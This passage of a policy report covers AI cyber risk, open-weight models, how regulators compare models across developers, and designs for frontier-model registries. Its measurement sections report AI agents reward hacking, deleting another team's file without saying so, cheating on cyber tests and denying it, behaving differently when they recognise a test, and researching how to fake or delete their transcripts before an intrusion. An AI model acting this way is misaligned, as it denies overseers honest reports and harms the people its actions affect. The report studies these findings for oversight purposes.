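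A fix can also help attackers, who can study it to work out the flaw. The developers of an open-source program often publish a fix in its code before the update reaches users. Lee, in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each. Shortening the wait between publishing a fix and delivering it would help more than months of preparation. Preparation would not have closed this gap, because every new fix opens it again.

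Governments and companies have not always used the available time well. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned in June that AI would dramatically accelerate cyber threats within months. Political infighting in Washington and confusion about how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations.

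*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical software flaws that people named "Black October". Lambert takes reports of overstretched security teams as a sign that the system is working, because more people are trying to repair the internet. But he expects the number of discovered flaws to keep rising for a long time. If so, a lag of several months before a guarded capability becomes available elsewhere gives defenders time to make useful progress on repairs, but not to finish them.

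Some organisations can also make better use of this time than others. ORF Middle East notes that only a few hundred approved organisations can use the most capable American cyber models, and that nobody can predict who will be attacked next. A large software company might spend the whole interval repairing its products while a hospital waits for access. The hospital still benefits when its suppliers fix their software, but it cannot use the guarded model to check its own network.

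AISI's estimates apply only to cyber capability. Five months could be enough to repair a browser, but preparing defences against a new pathogen may take much longer because developing and distributing a vaccine is usually slower than updating a program.

### The case for open weights

Unequal access is one of the better arguments for releasing model weights. ORF Middle East thinks open models may be the only realistic basis for cyber defence in most countries and companies in the near term. It also argues that American restrictions have shifted the lead in open models to China without reducing attacks.

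The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used one of these models, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, considers this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Hugging Face also has unusual expertise in AI, so its success is limited evidence of what a hospital could do.

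Open weights have benefits beyond security. Organisations can run a model without sending private data to its developer, adapt it to languages that large companies neglect, and use it without worrying that the developer will change or withdraw it. Researchers can examine the model's internal workings, which some safety research requires. Casper and colleagues mention that DeepSeek's R1 made independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier. Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report* for the view that such benefits may outweigh the additional risk of an open release.

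Many of these benefits do not require the most dangerous capabilities. A school or a translator could use a model months behind the frontier, so delaying the release of a powerful cyber model would do them little harm. The delay would do more harm to defenders who face capable attackers now. Giving more defenders access to guarded models would help, but not those who are legally required to keep their data on their own computers, or whose government fears that an American company could cut them off.

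## Measuring capability across developers

Estimating how soon a guarded capability will be available elsewhere requires comparing models from different companies, and so does overseeing the whole market. If one company reports that its model passed 30% of a set of hacking tasks and another reports 67%, the second model may be better at hacking, or its developer may have given it more attempts. Readers often can't tell which from the published results, because companies test their own models in their own ways.

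### The case for governments doing the measuring

Whittlestone and Clark (2021) proposed in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* that governments build their own capacity to measure AI. They define measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty, and monitoring as repeating the measurement over time to reveal changes. For instance, a government might notice that AI tools for attacking computers were improving much faster than tools for defending them, and fund more work on defence.

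Whittlestone and Clark's main example is face recognition. In 2018 the Gender Shades research project found that commercial systems from five companies worked less consistently for some genders and skin types than for others. IBM, one of the five, improved its system in response. The next year the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which now houses CAISI, tested more than a hundred systems from many companies and found large differences of the same kind. Whittlestone and Clark expected published rankings to make companies compete on such qualities, even without new regulation.

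They wanted governments to choose the questions and keep the core data, although outside researchers could do some of the work. They predicted that otherwise private companies would fund measurement that served narrow commercial interests.

Under the proposal, governments would test only commercially available systems, with an ordinary customer's access. This limit matters more now than it did in 2021. Such access is enough to find bias in a face recognition product, but it would not cover models deployed only internally, or models such as Claude Mythos 5 that only selected customers can use. It also would not show what a model can do without its safeguards.

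### Why companies' own results are hard to compare

Differences in testing effort alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A solves a hacking task in 30% of attempts and model B in 20%. A's developer allows one attempt and reports 30%. B's developer allows five and counts any success, so it reports 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Both reports are accurate, but B appears more than twice as good as A, which would have scored 83% with five attempts.

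A model's settings can make a large difference to its test results. In Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast that ran over several messages succeeded about 45 percentage points less often when the model's reasoning mode was on.

Companies also disagree about which results should cause concern. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, surveyed the safety frameworks of its six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). All six cover at least two of three areas: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and dangerous autonomous behaviour. But their thresholds differ. Meta starts from a scenario for causing harm and asks which capabilities the scenario requires, such as PhD-level biology. OpenAI asks, among other things, whether a model gives a novice meaningful help. Two companies could therefore observe the same ability in their models, and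 only one might report that its model had crossed a threshold.

Another problem is who chooses the testers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors they selected. "Entirely" is too strong, since government bodies also test models, but the claim fairly describes most of what companies publish at product launches. The paper proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund independent evaluators.

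Shared methods would remove some of these differences. On 24 November NIST asked for comments on its draft guidance *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is about measuring uplift, the help AI gives a person beyond what they could already do. Comments are open until 22 February 2027, so an agreed method is still some way off.

### Who compares models today

Several organisations already compare models or companies, but they measure different things. One of them, the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, monitors the risks of Chinese and Western models.

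| Organisation | What it compares | What it can examine | Source of its authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Capabilities that affect national security, and safeguards | Models that developers supply under agreements, and open-weight models | The US government and the agreements |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Dangerous capabilities, safeguards and conduct during tests | Public models, and restricted models that developers supply | The UK government and developers' cooperation |
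| Epoch AI | General ability, combined from many tests | Models with enough test results | None beyond its reputation |
| Concordia AI | Dangerous capabilities and safety | Models from several countries | None beyond its reputation |
| Future of Life Institute | Companies' safety practices | Nine companies, in the July 2026 edition | None beyond its reputation |

CAISI has better access than Whittlestone and Clark proposed. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to test models before and after release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) notes that developers may supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from August 2024, and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities,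 according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. CAISI needs no agreement to test an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2.

CAISI was recently renamed CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its first benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) with Scale AI appeared in October. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly. The best models answered about 67% correctly.

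DualChem also tests models' judgement about which questions to answer. Scale's researchers expected models to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, but found no such pattern. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use. The questions are secret, so developers can't train their models on them. The government chose the subject and a private company supplied much of the expertise, which is close to the division of labour Whittlestone and Clark recommended.

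The government's side of such partnerships has become less open. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that CAISI had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had staff reporting to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, had described a plan to move three senior officials there. Closer ties could help test results reach people who can act on them, but they also make it harder for outsiders to trust a favourable result, particularly if they can't read the research behind it.

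*NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026) describes a separate NIST programme for comparing AI models, starting with quantum science, genomics and public safety. A government will learn more from tests in these subjects about where AI is useful than about which models could help an attacker.

AISI comes closest to the kind of monitoring Whittlestone and Clark describe, because its Frontier AI Trends Report tracks capabilities over time. AISI has also tested Mythos 5, but it depends on the developer's cooperation to test restricted models like this one.

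Epoch AI faces a different difficulty, which is that most models have taken different tests. Its Capabilities Index estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a steepness a for each test. The model's expected score on a test is then:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope a is 0.1, a model ten points above the difficulty should score about 73%. Epoch AI chooses the values that best fit all the known scores, so it can place two models on one scale even if they never took the same test, as long as other models link those tests. A single number can still mislead an overseer, because a model that writes well and hacks badly could have the same index value as one with the opposite strengths.

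The Future of Life Institute's index grades companies on their safety practices, not on the capability of their models, so a company with any grade could have a very dangerous model or a fairly weak one. An overseer would want to know about both safety practices and capability, because a weak safety programme matters more at a company with highly capable models.

Independent testers don't always test for the same dangers. The February 2026 edition of Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* assesses models for cyber offence, manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication, but not for biological weapons, which are central to most American safety frameworks. Combining results from several good testers may therefore not give a complete comparison of the market.

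### How often AI agents cheat

On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of how models behave on safety tests. It includes 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. The results that drew the most attention concern reward hacking, in which an agent takes a shortcut that earns a good score without doing the job properly.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes how Gray Swan tested each of 20 models on 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, running every variant five times. In one case, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

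| Model | Developer | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Several | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
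| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These figures measure how agents behaved on ordinary tasks, not how capable they are. GPT-6.2 Astra's low cheating rate is not evidence that it would be bad at hacking, and a weak model might cheat rarely because it fails to find the loopholes. A regulator that used this table to rank models by danger could put the most capable ones at the bottom.

The company's name is also a poor guide to how often a model cheats, so a buyer or overseer needs a result for the particular model. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, although Google made both, and Anthropic's Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5.

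Small differences in the table mean little because the scores are imprecise. For Opus 5.5, plausible values range from 1.2% to 7.8%. Each score is also an average over the 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, the same as a model that cheated 4% of the time in every scenario. A company whose work resembled that one scenario could see far more cheating from the first model than its average score would indicate.

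The ranking changes on other tests. Google had some of the strongest models on indirect prompt injection and the weakest on reward hacking. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. The Ukrainian site InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) puts the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks would succeed at 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

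Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and publishes the results for free, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Whittlestone and Clark's prediction about commercial measurement has partly come true, although anyone can use the public results. Gray Swan keeps its questions private so that they stay out of training data, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are fair.

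Its co-founder Zico Kolter hopes that the tracker will start a "race to the top" in safety as well as capability. IBM's response to Gender Shades suggests that a public comparison can have this effect. Comparisons are most likely to influence companies whose customers care about the results. An attacker looking for a model without effective safeguards could use the same rankings to find one.

### What developers tell one another

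Companies know things about their own models that no outside tester has found. The Frontier Model Forum says developers share some of this through workshops, conferences, partnerships with outside experts and voluntary disclosure to one another. Its members might use these channels to warn one another about a new jailbreak or an unexpected capability.

The Forum publishes general accounts of how its members assess risk, including the survey of their thresholds, but these don't show which company warned which or what the recipient did about it. Some secrecy is justified, because a public warning about a working jailbreak would also inform attackers. A government could receive such warnings in confidence, but it can't count on a voluntary exchange among companies to provide all the information it needs.

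The exchange also leaves out much of the market. All six members in the Forum's survey are American, so the Chinese developers and Mistral might not receive warnings shared through the exchange.

Rival developers can sometimes go further by testing each other's models. VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* describes how the two companies did this with their public models and published their findings. Both found that their reasoning models resisted jailbreaks better than general chat models such as GPT-4.1. This evidence is useful because a competitor has more reason than the developer to look for faults. But the tests covered only two companies' public models, and either company could decline to repeat them.

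### Models that recognise or exploit a test

A comparison can also fail because of how the models behave during testing. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release.

When models recognise tests, their ranking can be distorted as well as their individual scores. Suppose two models would each cheat on 20% of real tasks, but never when they suspect a test. If model A suspects a test in 90% of the scenarios and model B in 10%, their measured cheating rates will be 2% and 18%. A tester would conclude that A was much more honest, when it was only better at recognising tests. Gray Swan's figures do not show how much of the gap between models comes from differences in test recognition.

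Cheating can inflate a capability score. The UK AI Security Institute found that every model it examined for cheating tried to cheat in its cyber tests, which require a model to find a hidden piece of text while staying within set limits. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates over 475 runs for each model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. These rates can't be compared directly with Gray Swan's figures because the tasks and models were different.

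If two models can each solve 50 of 100 tasks as intended, and one solves ten more through loopholes, that model will score 60 and the other 50. NIST (2025) warns that such comparisons penalise models that follow the intent of the instructions. In a hacking test, however, finding a way around the limits may itself be evidence of hacking skill. The tester needs to record those ten successes separately rather than count them as ordinary solutions or discard them.

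Asking models whether they cheated does not reliably reveal cheating. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI thinks some may have misunderstood what was allowed.

Records of what a model did are better evidence, if the model can't alter them. OpenAI's agents tried to alter theirs before they attacked Hugging Face in July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents did extensive research on how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts. They mistakenly believed that the automatic scorer would check how they had reached their answers. A tester therefore needs to keep records where the model can't reach them and include tasks that closely resemble real work.

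### Measurement, access and the power to act

The market arguably already has oversight, because CAISI has agreements with five leading American developers, AISI examines models from several countries, and private groups publish comparisons. Companies may improve their products to avoid a poor ranking. Governments can also use these findings to issue warnings, fund defences and decide which models their departments use.

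Measuring capability across developers helps an overseer compare their models, but a ranking of the models by capability does not show their combined risk. That risk also depends on how many people can use each model and how well defenders could respond.

Access is less secure than the number of agreements suggests, as METR's investigation at OpenAI shows. Wijk and colleagues initially had two days on the premises. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, and gave them a broader set of transcripts. This greatly improved the evidence. But OpenAI chose the dates they could investigate, and the scope left out earlier incidents in training and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. An investigator with a legal right to the records could have investigated those events without an invitation.

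Even full access would not give a tester the power to delay a release or require a safeguard, and METR lacks that power at Anthropic too. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework the White House finalised in August for testing frontier models was voluntary and had not been made public. Outsiders therefore can't check what the government expects to happen after a bad result.

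One reason to keep the three functions apart is that a company may show more to a tester that can't punish it. Another is that a tester with no say over a release has less reason to slant its findings to suit a decision. The arrangement works only if the tester can get access to the model and its findings reach a body that can act on them.

*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments should require developers to report their models' capabilities, incidents and stocks of computing hardware, and should protect employees who raise concerns. Without such information, a developer could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. Governments would also need to follow progress abroad, where their reporting rules may not apply.

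## What a registry of frontier models would do

A registry of frontier models would be an official record in which developers must enter specified facts about their models or themselves. Government testers can compare only the models they know about, and a registry would help them find others. Stockbrokers, drug manufacturers and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens already have to register with the US government.

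### Lists, reports, audits and licences

A registry is easily confused with other ways of gathering information about AI. They differ in what happens to a developer that does not take part and in what happens if the information reveals a danger.

| Instrument | If the developer does not take part | If the information reveals a danger |
|---|---|---|
| Public list | Usually nothing, and someone else may add the model | Readers can avoid the model |
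| Safety report | Criticism, or a penalty if a law requires the report | The developer decides what to do |
| Audit | The developer has no independent support for its claims | The auditor reports it to whoever is entitled to the findings |
| Registry | The developer breaks the law | Officials know, but need some other power to act |
| Licence | The developer may not build or release the model | Officials can refuse, suspend or withdraw permission |

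The US Foreign Agents Registration Act shows how a registry can be compulsory without requiring permission. As Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, people who agree to act for a foreign principal, such as a government, must register with the Department of Justice within ten days, but they do not need the department's approval to take on the client. Wilful violations can bring up to five years in prison, a $250,000 fine, or both.

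A registry does not have to be public either. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) treats having a registration scheme and letting the public search it as separate criteria.

A scheme's name does not reliably indicate its powers. Guha and colleagues note that regulators do not clearly distinguish registration from licensing. For example, all American makers of medical devices must register, but the riskier devices can also need approval before sale.

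### From a short proposal to a detailed design

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) proposed that governments set up national registries in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, published four months after OpenAI released GPT-4. They argued that policymakers knew only what AI companies chose to disclose, and that even the companies could only guess what their competitors were building.

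*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) worked the idea out in detail. Hadfield was one of its four authors, and Cuéllar and O'Reilly also collaborated on it, so its design develops the earlier proposal and is not independent support for it.

| Question | 2023 proposal | 2024 design |
|---|---|---|
| Who registers? | Developers of models near or slightly above GPT-4, judged by size and capability | Developers of models that meet any one of four conditions |
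| When? | Before anyone deploys or uses the model | Before public release |
| Which facts? | Size, training methods, training data and known capabilities | Also company details, openness, outline of the architecture, computing capacity, security, test results and monitoring |
| Who sees them? | The government, in confidence | Approved officials, while the public can check only whether a model is on the registry |
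| How do entries stay current? | Not specified | Developers confirm or correct them twice a year |
| What are the penalties? | Substantial ones, including at least removal from the registry | Fines, such as a percentage of annual turnover |
| What must customers do? | Use only registered models | Check that a model is on the registry if it meets the conditions |

McKernon and colleagues give example figures for the four conditions:

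- Training used at least 10²⁶ FLOP.
- The training data contained at least 10¹⁴ tokens.
- The model has at least 10¹² active parameters, meaning those it uses at any one time.
- Training used at least 10²³ FLOP, and the model either learned mainly from data in a high-risk field, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or has shown that it can make harm in that field easier.

They chose these figures to exclude every model released before January 2024 but include the next generation.

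Registration would come later than in some other industries. In the United States, drug companies register new drugs before clinical trials, pesticide makers register before manufacture, and nuclear operators register from the design stage. McKernon and colleagues accept that an AI model could cause harm before its release, for instance if someone stole its weights. They still chose the later date because developers could then report more accurate facts and would not have to register experiments they never released. Registration at that date would not cover internal deployment.

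The design gives customers a large part in enforcement. A phone maker that built an unregistered model into its products could face a fine, so it would want proof of registration from the developer. McKernon and colleagues compare this to banks' duty to verify their customers' identities. They do not expect governments to prosecute every member of the public who uses an unregistered chatbot.

Many of the registries that McKernon and colleagues take as precedents have stronger powers than the one they propose. The EU's chemicals law, REACH, requires companies to register substances they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year, and officials evaluate the submissions and can restrict a substance. American laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens face inspections and background checks. McKernon and colleagues leave out compulsory safety standards and licences because they think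 AI safety testing is too immature to support them. The success of these registries is therefore only partial evidence that a registry of AI models would work.

### A specimen entry

Suppose a company called Northgate starts training a model, Heron, in January. Under the 2024 design, it does not have to tell anyone. In June, Northgate prepares to sell access to Heron and submits this entry.

| Field | Northgate's entry |
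|---|---|
| Developer | Northgate Inc., with its address, company number and emergency contact |
| Openness | Closed weights, training data and code |
| Size | 4 trillion parameters, of which 500 billion are active |
| Training compute | 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, including all later training |
| Training data | 50 trillion tokens of text, images and audio |
| Architecture | A transformer, the standard design for language models, with an outline of its layers |
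| Hardware | A cluster that can perform 5 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, rented from a named cloud company |
| Security | A description of how Northgate protects the weights, data and code |
| Uses | Writing, programming and research |
| Test results | Completed a simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts |
| Monitoring | What Northgate tracks after release, and which findings trigger a response |

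Heron must be on the registry because of its training compute. Its training data and active parameters are only half of what would otherwise qualify it.

An official can check some of the figures with arithmetic. Training compute equals the cluster's capacity, multiplied by the share of that capacity in use and the training time. The official asks Northgate for the last two figures, and it replies that training took 116 days, or about 10⁷ seconds, at 40% of capacity. The calculation is then:

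5 × 10¹⁹ × 0.4 × 10⁷ = 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This matches the entry. If cloud records showed that training had taken ten months at the same rate, Northgate would have to explain the discrepancy. Under the design, the reported figure should be within 10% of an independent assessment.

The test result is harder to judge. Even if no other model on the registry has completed a similar attack more than once in ten attempts, the official cannot conclude that Heron is the best at hacking, because the design does not require companies to use the same test. Northgate could even have submitted a complete entry without testing Heron's hacking ability, because developers have to report only the tests they conduct.

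If the official believes the result, they could check whether Northgate has broken an existing law, ask the company to let CAISI test Heron, or warn hospitals and power companies. But the registry gives the official no power to delay the release, so Heron goes on sale in July.

Customers can look Heron up and see that Northgate has registered it. McKernon and colleagues also suggest a visible symbol for registered models, like the padlock web browsers show beside secure sites. The symbol would not prove that Heron is safe, just as a padlock does not prove that an online shop is honest, and customers could easily mistake it for government approval.

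Northgate releases improved versions of Heron in the autumn. A version needs a complete new entry if it exceeds the most capable earlier version by a set margin, for example 20%, in size, compute, data or a dangerous capability. Otherwise Northgate can just report its name. Suppose Northgate releases four versions, each 19% larger than the last. The fourth is about twice the size of the original (1.19⁴ ≈ 2), but none of the four exceeds the 20% margin for size.

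The twice-yearly update should reveal the change, though perhaps months late. The US Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports in September 2024, but McKernon and colleagues thought these would put constant pressure on developers for little extra safety information. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), signatories to the EU's code of practice already report within five days of a confirmed update, and at least every six months for their most capable models.

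### Registering models by compute

The value of a registry depends heavily on what it includes. Three cases are particularly difficult:

- **A cheap but capable model.** A small company trains a strong model with far less compute than the leading developers use.
- **A fine-tuned open-weight model.** A group downloads a model and trains it a little further, which is called fine-tuning, to make it better at hacking.
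- **A model for internal use only.** A large developer uses its strongest model for research and never releases it.

A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would miss some well-known models, as figures in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) show.

| Model | Training compute | Above 10²⁵ FLOP? | Above 10²⁶ FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | No | No |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP (estimate) | Yes | No |
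| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes | No |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP (estimate) | Yes | No |

A fixed compute threshold also misses more models as training becomes more efficient. McKernon and colleagues cite research suggesting that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight to nine months. At nine months per halving, performance that took 10²⁶ FLOP to reach would take only about 6 × 10²⁴ three years later. As training runs grow, the threshold would also cover models that are no longer at the frontier.

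LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on California's plans, replies that governments have to revise thresholds in every field, and can do so here. Revising them would help with efficiency gains, but not if capability came mainly from something other than training compute.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives OpenAI's o1 as an example. OpenAI released it in September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The model performed better by using more computing power on each answer. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and programming but was almost certainly below the bill's threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the existing compute thresholds it examined attaches any duty to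 the computing power a model uses to answer.

Even the training compute can be hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include failed training runs, or the compute used to generate synthetic training data. States might answer differently, so a developer could have to register a model in one state but not another.

Fine-tuning raises a similar problem. It typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so a law that counted only the extra training would miss almost every altered copy. McKernon and colleagues count the original training too, so an altered copy would qualify if the original did. The group would then have to register the copy before releasing it to the public, but not if it kept the copy for its own attacks.

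### Registering models by capability

A capability threshold is closer to what an overseer wants to know. It could include cheaply trained models and altered copies of existing models. A US House bill introduced in June 2026 also focuses on capability. It would require frontier developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026).

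Finding out which models qualify is difficult. Guha and colleagues point out that researchers have no agreed way to measure catastrophic risk, and that a model may cross the threshold only after its release. Capability thresholds can also become outdated. One proposal from 2024 would have included models that scored at least 1300 on the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Frontier models passed that score long ago.

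Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that if discovering a dangerous capability brings new legal duties, a developer has a reason not to look for it. Officials could reduce this incentive by requiring every large developer to run the same tests, whatever the results, or by running the tests themselves. They would still need a way to find smaller developers whose models should be tested.

### Registering companies instead of models

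Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers as organisations. Their example rule covers any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They discuss regulation in general, but a registry could use the same rule.

A drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can concentrate on the product. A failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank. AI developers resemble banks because they constantly change their models and how they use them.

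A company-based registry, like the company-wide reviews that Brundage favours, could cover internal deployment and would not depend on what counts as a new model. The company could report important new capabilities in any of its models at regular intervals, and report major decisions between those dates. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a related proposal by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which would make firms disclose the role of AI in developing new models.

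Companies might try to avoid the threshold by splitting their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat linked companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few large developers.

Cheap models are a more serious problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that if dangerous capabilities spread widely, regulating the largest companies would be necessary but might not be enough. They say they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. Their concession matters more now that the best open-weight models trail the frontier by only a few months.

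Lawmakers can combine developer-based and model-based thresholds, as California's SB 53 does (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would set stricter duties for larger developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

### Registering chips

Chips are physical objects, so large stocks of them are easier to find than software. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. One would license or monitor stocks of as few as 16 H100s, which are common Nvidia AI chips. Two others would start at 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations per second, or roughly 100 and 1,000 H100s.

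A chip register might reveal the developer of a model that was cheap to train. A cluster just small enough to stay off the register, at just under 10¹⁷ operations per second, would need more than a year at full speed to train a model like DeepSeek-V3. Most developers would want to finish sooner, so they would use enough chips to appear on the register, under their own name or a cloud company's.

Fine-tuning is much harder to detect. If fine-tuning used 1% of the compute of the original training run, the same cluster could fine-tune DeepSeek-V3 in about four days. If a company used a model only internally, officials would learn that the company had many chips, but not what it was doing with them.

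*The Closing Window* sets out two conditions for compute thresholds to work. Training an advanced model must require large, monitored clusters, and models trained below the threshold must not be dangerous. The first condition might fail if a developer spreads training across many small clusters. Governments could respond by limiting the memory in unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, but skilled developers might evade these measures too.

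| What triggers registration | Cheap but capable model | Fine-tuned open-weight model | Model for internal use only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above 10²⁶ FLOP | Missed | Included if the original passed the threshold and the group releases its version | Missed if registration happens only at release |
| A dangerous capability | Included if someone tests it | Included if someone tests the altered version | Included if registration happens earlier and the developer tests honestly |
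| AI spending above $1 billion a year | Missed | Missed | Included |
| A large stock of chips | Owner of the chips probably included, model missed | Missed | Owner of the chips included, model missed |

The best arrangement is probably a register of large developers that covers their internal models, plus a capability rule for anyone who releases a model. Chip records could help officials find developers who should have registered. A small group that privately fine-tuned an open-weight model would still escape notice.

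### Objections and replies

A registry would attract spies because it would bring together several companies' secrets. McKernon and colleagues cite a precedent, the theft of 22.1 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management, discovered in 2015. Their proposal and that of Hadfield and colleagues therefore leave the weights and training data with the developers. The 2024 design also omits the locations of data centres and any architectural details that would let someone copy a model. This limits the damage from a leak, but an attacker could still use test results to identify which models were worth stealing.

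Officials could misuse the information too. Mehta considers this danger in a similar reporting system and proposes limiting how officials may use the data, collecting as little as possible, and giving the powers an expiry date.

Another objection is that honest companies would register while dangerous ones ignored the requirement. Hadfield and colleagues accept that most companies that comply would mean no harm. They see this as useful, because a company that refused to register would attract attention from investigators. But that works only if officials notice the missing company and pursue it.

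Registration alone will not produce accurate records, even from respectable organisations. Guha and colleagues cite a study that found almost 55% of a sample of clinical trials had violated federal reporting rules. Violators faced possible penalties of thousands of dollars a day, but officials had been reluctant to impose them.

Registration may also burden small companies more than large ones. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* warns that licensing could disadvantage companies with fewer resources and concentrate the market, and adds that many such concerns also apply to registration. A high spending threshold would exempt small companies, but the registry would then omit their most capable models.

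Foreign developers could ignore a national registry. A Hoover Institution paper argues that no jurisdiction can decide alone which capabilities exist, because many countries develop AI and the knowledge is public. This is a strong reason to doubt that one country's registry could stop a capability from spreading, but a weaker reason not to keep records. The United States could ban American hosting companies from offering an unregistered Chinese model, though it could not recall copies already downloaded. American officials could also test open-weight models, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, and write the registry entries themselves.

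Some critics fear that registration would turn into licensing. McKernon and colleagues say they do not intend a registry as a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but they list licensing and compulsory off switches among the measures it could make possible. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out a path from registration to licensing. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and might eventually need approval before training.

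The 2023 proposal comes close to licensing in one respect. It would remove a developer from the registry for inadequate or deceptive disclosures, and make it illegal to use an unregistered model. An official could therefore take a model off the market by judging its developer's disclosures inadequate. Lawmakers who wanted only a registry could prevent this by letting officials reject an entry only for missing or false facts, and by setting a deadline for their decision.

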